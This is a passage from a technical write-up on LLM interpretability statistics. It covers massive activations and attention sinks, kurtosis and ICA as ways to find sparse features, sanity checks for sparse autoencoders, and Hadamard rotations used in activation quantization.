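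where $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $s$, and $\lambda_k$ is unusually large. For a randomly oriented $h$, the average of $(s \cdot h)^2$ is 1. At an angle of 60 degrees with $d$ = 4,096 it is 1,024, so even moderate alignment with the trigger direction $s$ multiplies the output by a thousand.

The massive coordinates have nearly the same trigger direction and differ mainly in $\lambda_k$, so they should become large together and in a fixed ratio. The standard deviations above fit this well, because each is 5.5% of its coordinate's mean, as it would be if one common factor scaled both values.

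The first token aligns with the trigger because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is 1 in every head, so an attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. In Llama 2 7B, 99.65% of vocabulary tokens produce massive activations when placed first. Most exceptions are rare characters whose embeddings barely changed during training. Periods and newlines attend mostly to themselves in early layers, so attention affects them in a similar way.

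The residual stream then carries the values onward. Later blocks add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to these coordinates, until a block near the end cancels the massive values by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, layer 2 creates the massive activations and layer 31 cancels them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces their emergence to a single layer, but Owen and colleagues saw the values grow from layer to layer in several Gemma models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained models with a linear map in place of each MLP block, or with attention blocks only. These models built up smaller spikes, of 600 to 700, over several layers, so massive activations can arise without the quadratic amplifier, though it produces them efficiently.

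Finally, normalization before the next block makes the affected tokens' vectors nearly identical, even for tokens as different as "Summer" and a period. Suppose a vector with 4,096 entries contains 2,557 and −1,507, and its other entries have a typical size of 0.5. Rescaling it from its length of about 2,968 to length 64 turns the two large entries into 55 and −32 and shrinks the others to about 0.01. Two vectors with these same large entries but unrelated other entries have a cosine similarity of about 0.9999.

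### A single gating coordinate

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the assumption that $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) \approx z$ in six models. If it holds, the vectors before and after SiLU should have a cosine similarity and a length ratio near 1. These are 0.97 and 0.81 in Llama 2 7B, but only 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mao and colleagues judge that only Llama 2 7B comes close to satisfying the assumption.

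They attribute the spike to one coordinate of the MLP block's input. In Llama-3.2-1B this is coordinate 894, which has a value of about 8.8 on the first token, where every other coordinate is below 2 in absolute value. Write the input as $h = c\,e + r$, where $e$ is the unit vector of that coordinate and $r$ is everything else. As $c$ grows, SiLU keeps the terms whose gate weight on this coordinate is positive and removes those whose weight is negative. The output approaches $c^2$ times a fixed vector, so growth is still quadratic, but SiLU no longer has to act like the identity on every term. In Llama-3.2-1B, one term supplies almost all of the fixed vector and writes mainly to the massive coordinates.

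A purely quadratic block gives the same output for $h$ and $-h$, whereas under the gating account only one sign produces massive activations. When Mao and colleagues set coordinate 894 of the first token to −25, the massive activations disappeared, which favors their gating account.

Their claim that this coordinate alone controls massive activations is harder to accept. They measured how much attention the first token receives in the next layer, averaged over heads and positions. This score was 0.89 at the coordinate's original value of 8.8 and stayed near 0.89 at every setting down to −2.5, including 0. They report that the massive activations also persisted at these settings. Setting the coordinate to 0 removes its contribution, so the rest of the vector must also help trigger the spike. Below −7.5, the attention score fell to about 0.46. Part of this remaining score is unavoidable because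 the first token can attend only to itself. Uniform attention in a ten-token sentence would give a score of 0.29.

### Competing accounts of attention sinks

Massive activations usually occur on the same tokens as attention sinks, and researchers disagree about which depends on the other. Sun, Chen and colleagues argue that massive activations draw attention to their tokens, which then add a nearly constant vector to the attention output. When they gave a GPT-2 model explicit learned biases for this purpose, it developed no massive activations. Owen and colleagues reproduced this in GPT-2 but not in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, where the largest activation was 1,416 without the biases and 1,512 with them. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) also treats massive activations as the cause of sinks, and shows that sinks and very long first-token vectors appear at the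 same layers in six models.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues separated the two by training 7-billion-parameter models with different designs. The sink ratio below measures how often attention heads concentrate on the first token.

| Change to the model or training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Second normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
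| Bounded function of each coordinate instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention output scaled by a gate that depends on the current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

A model can have frequent sinks with small activations, or rare sinks with very large ones. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that weakening the gradient through one part of attention suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place.

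Interventions on already trained models give a different answer for some architectures. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) held the three largest massive coordinates fixed at every layer. The share of attention going to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049 in Llama-3-8B, barely changed in GPT-2, and rose from 0.640 to 0.713 in Pythia-410m. The test used only eight sequences, but the difference between the models is large.

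These results are compatible, because Llama-3-8B learned to form sinks through massive activations, while a model that cannot produce such values learns to form them another way. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) points out that nearly all these experiments used models with full attention. The findings may therefore not carry over to newer hybrid models.

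### How a few tokens determine the kurtosis

Suppose that a coordinate has a standard Gaussian distribution except on 0.1% of tokens, where its value is 100. The mean is 0.1, the variance is about 10.99 and the fourth central moment is about 99,604. The excess kurtosis over tokens is

$$\frac{99{,}604}{10.99^2} - 3 \approx 822 .$$

Without those tokens it is 0. The value 100 does not meet the usual definition of massive, because it is only about 150 times the median absolute value. So a model reported to have no massive activations may still have an unusable kurtosis. For example, Owen and colleagues count one of their retrained Llama models as free of massive activations, although its largest activation is 158 and its median is 0.7.

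Larger values hardly raise the kurtosis further. If a share $p$ of tokens has the same enormous value, the excess kurtosis approaches

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6 ,$$

whatever that value is. In Llama 2 13B, where only the first token is affected, sampling every position of 4,096-token texts would give about 4,091 for a massive coordinate. With 1,024-token texts, the result would be about 1,019. The kurtosis would mostly measure where the analyst cut the documents.

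Massive activations also distort covariances, and therefore whitening. If one token in 4,096 has a value of 2,557 in some coordinate, that coordinate has a variance of about 1,600, compared with perhaps 0.25 on ordinary tokens. Two coordinates that are both massive on that token would have an overall correlation close to 1 or −1, even if they are unrelated on ordinary tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* proves that if the first token's vector is long enough compared with the others, one singular value of the activation matrix must dominate. The leading principal component then mainly identifies first tokens. Projections onto randomly chosen directions are affected too, since a vector of length 2,968 has a typical projection of about 46.

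Replacing the fourth power with a function that grows more slowly does not solve the problem. Many ICA algorithms use the average of $\log\cosh z$, where $z$ is the standardized projection. This average is about 0.37 for a Gaussian but only 0.07 in the example with 0.1% of tokens at 100, because the spike raises the standard deviation to 3.3 and standardizing then shrinks the ordinary values toward 0.

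A ratio of quantiles avoids this. Let $Q_a$ be the value below which a share $a$ of the observations fall, and compute

$$R = \frac{Q_{0.975} - Q_{0.025}}{Q_{0.75} - Q_{0.25}} .$$

| Distribution | Excess kurtosis | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 0 | 2.91 |
| Same, with 0.1% of tokens at 100 | 822 | 2.91 |
| Gaussian plus a feature active on 0.13% of tokens, with 10% of the variance | 7.6 | 2.92 |
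| Laplace | 3 | 4.32 |

$R$ distinguishes a Laplace distribution from a Gaussian and is insensitive to the massive values. But it is also insensitive to the rare feature, which is as sparse as the Arabic-script feature described earlier. $R$ describes the bulk of the tokens, so finding sparse features still requires a measure that responds to rare values.

### A procedure for separating them

1. Note whether each text began with a BOS token. At each layer, list the tokens with entries above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. Also list tokens whose vectors are much longer than usual, since smaller spikes can distort kurtosis too.
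2. Group the listed tokens into BOS tokens, other first tokens, delimiters and the rest. For each group, compute the mean and standard deviation of the massive coordinates. If the values vary widely or fall on content words, examine those tokens separately.
3. Choose an exclusion rule based on position, token type or the massive coordinates, and apply it to all directions. Do not remove tokens because they are extreme on the direction under study. That would delete a rare feature along with the spikes and make almost any direction look Gaussian.
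4. Recompute the means, variances and whitening matrix after the exclusion. Report the kurtosis with and without the listed tokens, how many tokens you removed, and $R$ for both versions. Dropping the ten longest vectors is a useful first check, but a million positions from 1,024-token documents include nearly a thousand first tokens.
5. Repeat this at several layers. *From Attention to Activation* finds that the first token's kurtosis over coordinates generally rises through the layers of models trained without OrthoAdam.

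Dividing each vector by its length before ICA limits a massive value without removing it. Rotating the vectors spreads the value over more coordinates, but the same tokens remain extreme.

### Massive activations as sources

A massive activation fits some of ICA's premises well. To a good approximation, it adds a fixed vector $m$ to the residual stream when a binary variable $b$ is 1 and nothing when $b$ is 0. Its contribution $b\,m$ is linear in $b$, and $b$ is far from Gaussian. An ICA algorithm may well find a component for it, which would have very high kurtosis and look the same in repeated runs.

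The switch violates the independence premise. The first token has no earlier text, so variables that describe the context, such as whether the current word continues a quotation, cannot vary there as they do elsewhere. When the token is a period, its identity determines both the switch and much of the token's grammar. If ordinary sources already fill all $d$ dimensions, the switch also brings the number of sources to $d+1$, and no linear map can recover them all. Excluding the affected tokens removes the extra source, though the remaining sources may still depend on one another.

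Even a correctly recovered switch would reveal little about meaning, because in most models it marks position or punctuation, which can be read directly from the text. The size of the value depends heavily on training. Among the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues with perplexities of 10.0 or 10.1, the largest activation ranged from 92 to over 42,000. Zeroing massive activations causes large losses, but a network can depend just as heavily on a constant, so this doesn't show that they carry semantic information. Better evidence would be values that vary with content within one group of tokens and change the model's predictions. Replacing the values in each group with the group's mean tests for this, and it has had almost no effect in the models examined so far. Position and punctuation do not explain the massive activations on content words in Falcon-7B and Gemma 3,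 so those deserve a closer look.

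## Measuring directions that respond to sparse features

After an analyst excludes tokens with massive activations, some directions may still have heavy tails over the remaining tokens. Such a direction may be responding to a sparse feature. Excess kurtosis is an imperfect guide to these features because a sum of very sparse features can look almost Gaussian, and an algorithm that searches for heavy tails will find some even in Gaussian data.

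### The kurtosis of one feature

Let a feature $f$ be 1 on a share $p$ of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its mean is $p$, its variance is $p(1-p)$, and its fourth central moment is

$$p(1-p)^4 + (1-p)p^4 = p(1-p)\,[1 - 3p(1-p)] .$$

Dividing by the squared variance and subtracting 3 gives the excess kurtosis:

$$\kappa = \frac{1-6p(1-p)}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6 .$$

| Share of tokens on which the feature is on | Excess kurtosis |
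|---|---|
| 0.1% | 995 |
| 1% | 95 |
| 10% | 5.1 |
| 21% | about 0 |
| 30% | −1.2 |
| 50% | −2 |

High kurtosis can therefore reveal rare features but not common ones.

Real features also vary in strength, which raises the kurtosis further. If a feature is active on 1% of tokens and its strength there follows an exponential distribution, its excess kurtosis is about 597 instead of 95.

Skewness is a useful second check, because a sparse feature pushes the projection to one side only. An on/off feature with $p$ = 0.01 has a skewness of 9.8. Gaussian entries that share a random scale factor also have heavy tails, but their skewness is 0. *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024), which applies ICA to Llama 3 70B, notes that ICA components of word embeddings are almost always interpretable on one side only, as expected if they respond to sparse features.

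### Sums of sparse features

Adding independent features lowers the kurtosis, by the formula for sums given earlier. An equal-weight sum of 2,000 features, each on for 0.1% of tokens, has an excess kurtosis of only $995/2000$, or about 0.5, even though it is exactly 0 on 13.5% of tokens.

A projection onto a random direction $u$ weights the features unequally. If the features' directions $d_i$ are also random, the weights $u \cdot d_i$ behave like Gaussian draws, and this variation triples the excess kurtosis to about 1.5. In general, the excess kurtosis for rare features is about $3/k$, where $k$ is the average number of features active per token.

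One would hope to see much heavier tails along a feature's own direction, but overlap with other features dilutes these tails too. For random directions in $d$ dimensions, the squared overlap averages $1/d$, so with $n$ equally strong features, feature $i$ supplies a share

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)/d}$$

of the variance. Its contribution to the excess kurtosis is $w^2\kappa$. The following values are for 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Small, with each feature on for 0.1% of tokens.

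| Number of features | On per token | Excess kurtosis, random direction | Excess kurtosis, a feature's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 1.5 | 77 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

With 100,000 features, the projection looks Gaussian even along the feature's own direction, although each feature is as sparse as before. Choosing a better direction barely helps, because the largest share of the variance that a feature can supply along any direction, averaged over all $n$ features, is exactly $d/n$.

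Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, observed this effect when they tried to recover known features from artificial data by sparse coding, a forerunner of SAEs. They warn that the data start to look approximately Gaussian when there are far more features than dimensions. Their measure estimates the number of active features per token and is reliable up to about 20. It gave much lower values on token embeddings from three families of small language models than on Gaussian data. They also found that every layer of four BERT models was sparse, with the first and last layers the sparsest.

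### Why random directions look Gaussian

Random directions look nearly Gaussian for a reason that has little to do with the features. For a fixed token vector $x$ and a random direction $u$, the projection $u \cdot x$ is approximately a draw from a Gaussian with variance $|x|^2/d$. If the tokens' vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, the projections of many tokens onto one $u$ look like a mixture of these Gaussians. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) calls this the Diaconis–Freedman effect. It gives

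$$\kappa \approx 3\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(|x|^2)}{\operatorname{mean}(|x|^2)^2},$$

with the mean and variance taken over tokens. In the example with 2,000 features, the squared length roughly equals the number of features that are on, which has mean 2 and variance 2. The formula gives 1.5, as before.

The kurtosis along random directions therefore depends on how much the vectors vary in length. If the vectors are nearly equal in length and nearly perpendicular, most projections are close to Gaussian regardless of the data's structure, as *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) explains. *A concentration theorem for projections* (2012) offers a similar result to explain why data that are far from Gaussian in many dimensions often look Gaussian in one or two. Gaussian projections along random directions are therefore no evidence against sparse sources. Dividing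 every vector by its length first makes such projections almost inevitable, unless a few directions dominate the variance.

### ICA Lens

ICA looks for the least Gaussian directions. *ICA Lens* uses it on the premise that an interpretable direction should respond selectively to certain tokens, and so should be less Gaussian than a random one. Liu and Han fitted ICA to the token embeddings and to every layer's residual stream in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using one million activations per residual-stream layer.

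They divide each activation by its length before centering and whitening, a step they call row normalization. This made the algorithm converge more often. With a million raw activations, every component converged in only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, compared with 8 layers for normalized activations. Under the looser 95% rule mentioned earlier, the counts were 6 layers for raw activations and 10 for normalized ones. When a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again, down to a minimum of 16.

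Row normalization doesn't fit the ICA model exactly. If $x = As$, the normalized vector is $As/|As|$, which divides each source by a length that depends on all the sources, so the mixing is no longer the same linear map for every token. This matters little if the lengths are nearly constant, but an analyst should check that they are.

Liu and Han measured excess kurtosis over tokens along 32,768 random directions per layer, along the decoder directions of public SAEs, and along the ICA directions. In all three models, excess kurtosis was close to 0 along random directions, higher along SAE directions, and highest along ICA directions. The SAE result is more surprising than the ICA result, because SAE training does not reward kurtosis, whereas ICA directly optimizes for non-Gaussianity.

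### Reading the components

To check whether the components mean anything, annotators examined 50 randomly chosen components from each model. For each component, they read the tokens with the strongest scores, proposed a label, and wrote prompts to test it. They labeled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence, 8 with medium confidence and 7 with low confidence, while 8 remained unclear. Labels most often named a particular word or token, such as "after", but others described citations, video-game language or the repetition of an earlier section header.

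A second expert then tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new pairs of prompts, one that should activate the component and one that should not. This expert judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported, and rejected none. Liu and Han's own example shows how sharp the contrast can be. The "after" component in GPT-2 Small had a score of −22.4 on the word "after" in a sentence about going outside to play, and −1.0 when "when" replaced it. (The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary.)

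The annotation tables also list each component's excess kurtosis, which ranges from −1.1 to 298, with a median of about 24 for GPT-2 Small and 17 for Gemma 2 2B. Ten of the 150 components have excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, and only one of them received a high-confidence label, compared with 126 of the other 140. However, the annotators could see the kurtosis while they worked, which may have influenced their labels. The audit also covered only ICA components, so it provides no comparison with how often annotators would find a label for a random direction or an SAE direction.

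You can't tell from a component's kurtosis how often a feature is active. An on/off feature present on 3.4% of tokens has an excess kurtosis of 24, but a feature present on only 0.1% of tokens gives the same value if it supplies 16% of the component's variance and the rest is Gaussian.

### Kurtosis and context

Components with higher excess kurtosis tend to depend on less context. To measure how much context a component needs, Liu and Han took tokens on which it was strong and gave the model only the last few tokens of the text, up to 11. They recorded how many tokens it took for the component to rank among the 15 strongest again, with the same sign. A component's effective receptive field is the average of this number over its examples. The rank correlation between effective receptive field and excess kurtosis was between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models.

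The formula for on/off features suggests that topics often have lower kurtosis than individual words because they tend to last for many tokens, which makes them more common. A feature for a word that makes up 0.3% of tokens has an excess kurtosis of about 328, but a feature for a topic that covers 5% of tokens has only about 15. This difference would appear even if the model represented both equally clearly.

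This may also explain part of the link between kurtosis and interpretability. Liu and Han cite *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* for a positive correlation between the two in SAE features. They suggest that a feature tied to one word or phrase is easier to explain from a short list of examples. An analyst who keeps only the directions with the highest kurtosis would therefore get many word detectors and could miss broader variables, which are often of most interest.

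### Overlap with SAE directions

Liu and Han also compared each ICA component with the closest SAE direction in the same layer. Among the audited components, the median cosine similarity is between 0.42 and 0.44 in each model, and values range from about 0.1 to about 0.7. A random direction in 768 dimensions would have a best match of about 0.15 among 30,000 random directions, so the typical match is closer than chance would produce. For the components with the weakest matches, the nearest SAE feature was inactive on the token where the component was strongest.

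ICA and the SAEs can't find all the same directions, because ICA returns at most as many components as there are dimensions, whereas the SAEs have tens of thousands of features. In an example sentence about visiting a bank, SAE features mostly respond to single tokens, while some ICA components stay active across "bank", "deposit", "check" and "cash".

If ICA and an SAE find the same direction, that is some evidence that the direction reflects the activations and not an artifact of one algorithm. It is weaker evidence that the direction is an independent source, because both methods favor directions that are strongly active on few tokens. Both could find a heavy-tailed direction even if it were statistically dependent on many others.

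### How much kurtosis the search creates

FastICA, the algorithm that Liu and Han use, maximizes a measure of non-Gaussianity, so its components will look non-Gaussian on the data used to fit them. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) describes how this can happen even when the data are Gaussian. Some projections look non-Gaussian when the number of data points is comparable to the number of dimensions, but every projection looks Gaussian when there are far more data points than dimensions.

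Even with a million activations, a search through Gaussian data can find directions with high excess kurtosis. By the earlier argument, it can reach about $d^2/T$ for $d$ dimensions and $T$ tokens, which is 5.3 for Gemma 2 2B with its 2,304 dimensions. Seven of the 50 audited Gemma components have lower excess kurtosis than that. FastICA would probably find less extreme directions in Gaussian data, but one would have to run it to check.

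*Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) bounds this finite-sample effect, and the bound grows with the dimension of the space searched. Keeping fewer principal components before ICA therefore reduces the risk. With 576 components, a quarter of Gemma's dimensions, $d^2/T$ falls to 0.33.

Liu and Han compare ICA components with random directions in the original space, which doesn't show how much of the kurtosis comes from ICA's search. Projections onto those random directions mostly reflect the few principal components with the largest variance. ICA works on whitened activations, in which all principal components have equal variance, so the two kinds of direction measure different parts of the data. The following controls are fairer.

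1. Apply a random rotation to the whitened activations and compute the kurtosis of the resulting components. Any difference between these and the ICA components is due to the choice of rotation.
2. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the activations after row normalization. Draw the same number of vectors from a Gaussian with that mean and covariance, and run the same algorithm on them, with the same number of components and the same convergence rule. The kurtosis of the fitted components shows what the search can produce when there is nothing to find.
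3. Split the documents into two halves. Fit ICA on one half, then measure the kurtosis of the same directions on the other half without refitting. In the Gaussian control, it should fall back to about 0. For a component that responds to a real, recurring feature, it should stay high.
4. Replace each whitened activation with a vector of the same length pointing in a random direction. This keeps any heavy tails that come from variation in length and destroys everything else. If ICA finds components with similar kurtosis in these data, the original components may reflect only a shared scale.

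Splitting by document matters in the third control because a sparse component may come from a single text. One of the audited Qwen components has an excess kurtosis of 184 and a low-confidence label describing a memorized string in a code snippet. If that string occurs in only one document, the component's kurtosis will be near its background value in the half without that document.

The prompts in Liu and Han's audit serve as a small held-out test. A direction that only picked out a few unusual activations would be unlikely to respond as predicted to sentences an annotator had just written. For the components with well-supported labels, the search therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though it may still inflate their kurtosis.

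Low-kurtosis components are more suspect. *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* notes that if the data contain fewer independent components than ICA has to return, some of the components it returns will be pure noise. This may be why annotators found so little meaning in the audited components with excess kurtosis near 0.

### Firing frequencies in SAEs

SAEs raise a similar problem, because their training makes features sparse whether or not the sources are. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B that keep exactly 50 features active per token. An SAE with 32,768 features, eight times the model's 4,096 coordinates, therefore has an average feature frequency of 50/32,768, or 0.15% of tokens. This average would be the same if the activations were Gaussian. A wider SAE with 50 active features has a lower average frequency, as *Llama Scope* also reports, because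 the 50 are divided among more features.

The variation around the average is more informative, though training choices affect it too. The researchers aimed to have about 10% of features inactive on all of 100,000 tokens, and fewer than 2% active on more than 10% of tokens.

An SAE feature can be sparse even when the activations are exactly Gaussian along the direction it reads. Suppose a feature is active only when a standard Gaussian projection exceeds 3. It will be active on 0.13% of tokens, the same frequency as Arabic script in the earlier example, and its activity will have an excess kurtosis in the hundreds. But the projection itself has an excess kurtosis of 0, and the sparsity comes entirely from the threshold. A test of whether the activations are non-Gaussian must therefore use the projection, not the SAE's output.

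The opposite error is also possible, since an SAE can find a sparse feature whose projection is almost Gaussian. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) uses artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. In one version, every feature was active on 0.625% of samples. If all features had equal strength, the formulas above would give an excess kurtosis of about 0.3 along a feature's own direction and 0.15 along a random one. These would be hard to tell apart by searching for high kurtosis, yet one type of SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

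That SAE, called TopK, keeps a fixed number of features active for each sample. The three other types did far worse, recovering almost none of the features even though they explained about 67% of the variance. When Korznikov and colleagues made some features much more common than others, which is more realistic, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features, and an SAE is most likely to miss the rare features with the highest individual kurtosis.

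### Features that are active on many tokens

Not every SAE feature is sparse. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents (their term for the entries of an SAE's dictionary) that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. To test whether these dense latents are an accident of training, they removed the subspace the latents span from the activations of layer 25 and trained a new SAE on the remainder. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the activations.

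Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Each pair represents a single signed variable, with one latent for positive values and the other for negative ones. An SAE would represent a Gaussian variable the same way. If $z$ is a standard Gaussian, a pair of latents could compute $\max(z, 0)$ and $\max(-z, 0)$. Each has an excess kurtosis of about 2.4, even though $z$ has an excess kurtosis of zero.

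Several kinds of dense latent have a recognizable function:

- Some follow the token's distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text.
- Some separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words.
- In layer 25, some raise or lower the probability of all next tokens that begin with a certain letter. These make up about a fifth of the dense latents in that layer.
- Others affect how spread out the model's predictions are, without favoring particular tokens.
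- Some in the middle layers seem to follow whichever topic is currently active, so their meaning changes from text to text.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

A list of high-kurtosis directions would leave out many of these variables. For example, if token positions are spread evenly over a text, a direction that tracks position linearly has an excess kurtosis of −1.2. This variable is non-Gaussian, so ICA could in principle recover it, but only if the analyst also looks for negative kurtosis. Dense variables that are Gaussian are a bigger problem, because Comon's theorem allows at most one Gaussian source.

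### Random directions and random networks

Even a direction that passes the Gaussian and held-out controls may not reflect anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomized weights. A language model then explained 100 features from each SAE and used each explanation to predict where the feature was active. At 6.9 billion parameters, the predictions were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained model.

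The interpretability scores were close to chance in a different control, where Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but drew a new Gaussian embedding each time a token appeared. The SAEs also often reconstructed these activations much worse. The interpretable features in the random networks therefore seem to depend on the text. A word has the same embedding whenever it occurs, so even a random network receives an on/off variable for each word in the vocabulary, and most of these variables are very rarely on. The network's random weights then carry them into later layers.

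Random layers may also add some apparent sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian vectors through a small random network, an SAE could represent the output with fewer active features than it needed for the input. They leave open which of the two effects matters more in random transformers.

Heap and colleagues did find one difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. In the trained models, this number grew from layer to layer, while features in the random networks continued to respond to one or a few tokens. The average explanation score did not reflect this difference.

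Korznikov and colleagues instead randomized parts of the SAE and left the language model as it was. In one baseline, the decoder directions were random and never changed during training. In another, they could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting points. The researchers also tried starting directions from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, the baselines came close to fully trained SAEs:

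| Measure | Baselines | Trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Even with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, a direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This baseline can therefore learn a great deal, so its scores aren't evidence that random directions are as good as learned ones. The results show, however, that high scores on these measures are not enough to establish that an SAE has found the model's own features.

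Kurtosis might do better on this point, since Liu and Han found higher values along trained SAE directions than along random ones. But a random network would probably also show high kurtosis along directions that respond to single words. The most informative test would be to run ICA on a trained model and on a randomized copy, with the same tokens and held-out documents. A first-layer component that responds to "after" should appear in both. It could count statistically as a non-Gaussian source, but we could read its value directly from the text. Components that keep their kurtosis on held-out documents, depend on several tokens of context and have no counterpart in the randomized copy would be better candidates for variables the model has learned to compute.

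## Checking whether a quantization rotation makes activations Gaussian

Engineers who store activations at low precision often rotate them first, and papers on these methods often describe the rotated values as Gaussian or bell-shaped. These descriptions refer to histograms of coordinates, which a rotation can make look Gaussian without changing which sources ICA can recover. If a rotation made the activations jointly Gaussian, ICA could not recover any sources from them.

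### Large values and Hadamard rotations

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. In the simplest scheme, symmetric quantization with one step size per token, the step is the vector's largest absolute value divided by 7, and each entry rounds to the nearest multiple of the step. If one entry is 70 and the others lie between −4 and 4, the step is 10 and the others round to 0. Halving the largest absolute value would halve both the step and the largest possible rounding error. Asymmetric quantization spaces its levels from the smallest entry to the largest, so one huge entry makes its steps large too.

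A rotation can lower the largest value without changing what the network computes. Suppose a layer multiplies the row vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. For any orthogonal matrix $R$,

$$xW = (xR)(R^\top W),$$

because $RR^\top = I$. The engineer stores $R^\top W$ instead of $W$ and gives the layer $xR$ as its input. QuaRot, which Ashkboos and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this for the whole residual stream. Xiang and Zhang (2024), in *DFRot*, explain how the rotation cancels. One multiplies the embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$, and every matrix that reads from the stream by $R^\top$. Adding a block's output still works, since $xR + yR = (x+y)R$. So does RMSNorm, once its per-coordinate scales have moved into the next weight matrix, because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length. In exact arithmetic the model's predictions stay the same, and this rotation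 adds no work when the model runs.

One rotation inside the MLP block doesn't merge into the weights this way. It acts on the input to the down-projection, the block's last matrix. That input comes from a nonlinear function, and rotating before the function differs from rotating after it, so the model must rotate the input for every token. A dense rotation of 8,192 coordinates takes about 67 million multiplications, so engineers use a Hadamard matrix. Its entries are all $\pm1/\sqrt d$, and a fast algorithm applies it with about $d\log_2 d$ additions and subtractions, or 106,496 for $d$ = 8,192. SpinQuant, a later method, keeps this fast rotation but learns the mergeable ones by adjusting them to reduce the network's prediction loss.

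The toy example in the first section was already a Hadamard rotation. Its four directions are the columns of

$$H = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which turns $(1, -2, 1, 8)$ into $(4, -2, -5, 5)$. With 3 bits, the symmetric step is the largest value divided by 3. The original vector rounds to $(0, -2.67, 0, 8)$, with a total squared error of 2.44. The rotated vector rounds to $(3.33, -1.67, -5, 5)$, with a squared error of 0.56. Rotating back doesn't change the length of the error, so the rotation has removed more than three quarters of it.

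A Hadamard matrix can also create a large value. It turns $(3, 3, 3, 3)$ into $(6, 0, 0, 0)$, because all four entries add up in the first output. If we flip the sign of the last entry before multiplying, the output is $(3, 3, 3, -3)$. A randomized Hadamard rotation therefore flips each coordinate's sign at random before applying $H$. With four coordinates, half of the sign choices still produce a $6$ or $-6$, but with thousands of coordinates, the entries are extremely unlikely to all add up in one output.

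Narita and Sato (2026), in *Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals*, give bounds for the case in which $N$ coordinates have the same large values on every token, of size at most $L$. Without sign flips, their combined contribution to one rotated coordinate can reach $NL/\sqrt d$. With random signs, it stays below

$$L\sqrt{\frac{2N\ln(2d/\delta)}{d}}$$

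in every coordinate with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 64 such coordinates out of 4,096, the first bound is $L$, so it promises no reduction at all, and the second is $0.65L$ with 99% probability. For ten coordinates, however, the first bound is $0.16L$ and the second is $0.26L$. The random signs improve the guarantee only when many coordinates are large.

### When one token's coordinates look Gaussian

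The usual argument for a bell shape is the central limit theorem. Take one token's vector $x$ and draw the random signs $r_i$. The rotated coordinate $j$ is

$$y_j = \sum_i r_i h_{ij} x_i, \qquad |h_{ij}| = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

Each term is $+x_i/\sqrt d$ or $-x_i/\sqrt d$ with equal probability, and the terms are independent. Gim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SignRot*, work out what Lindeberg's condition requires here. Since the size of each term is fixed, the condition reduces to

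$$\frac{\max_i x_i^2}{\sum_i x_i^2} \to 0$$

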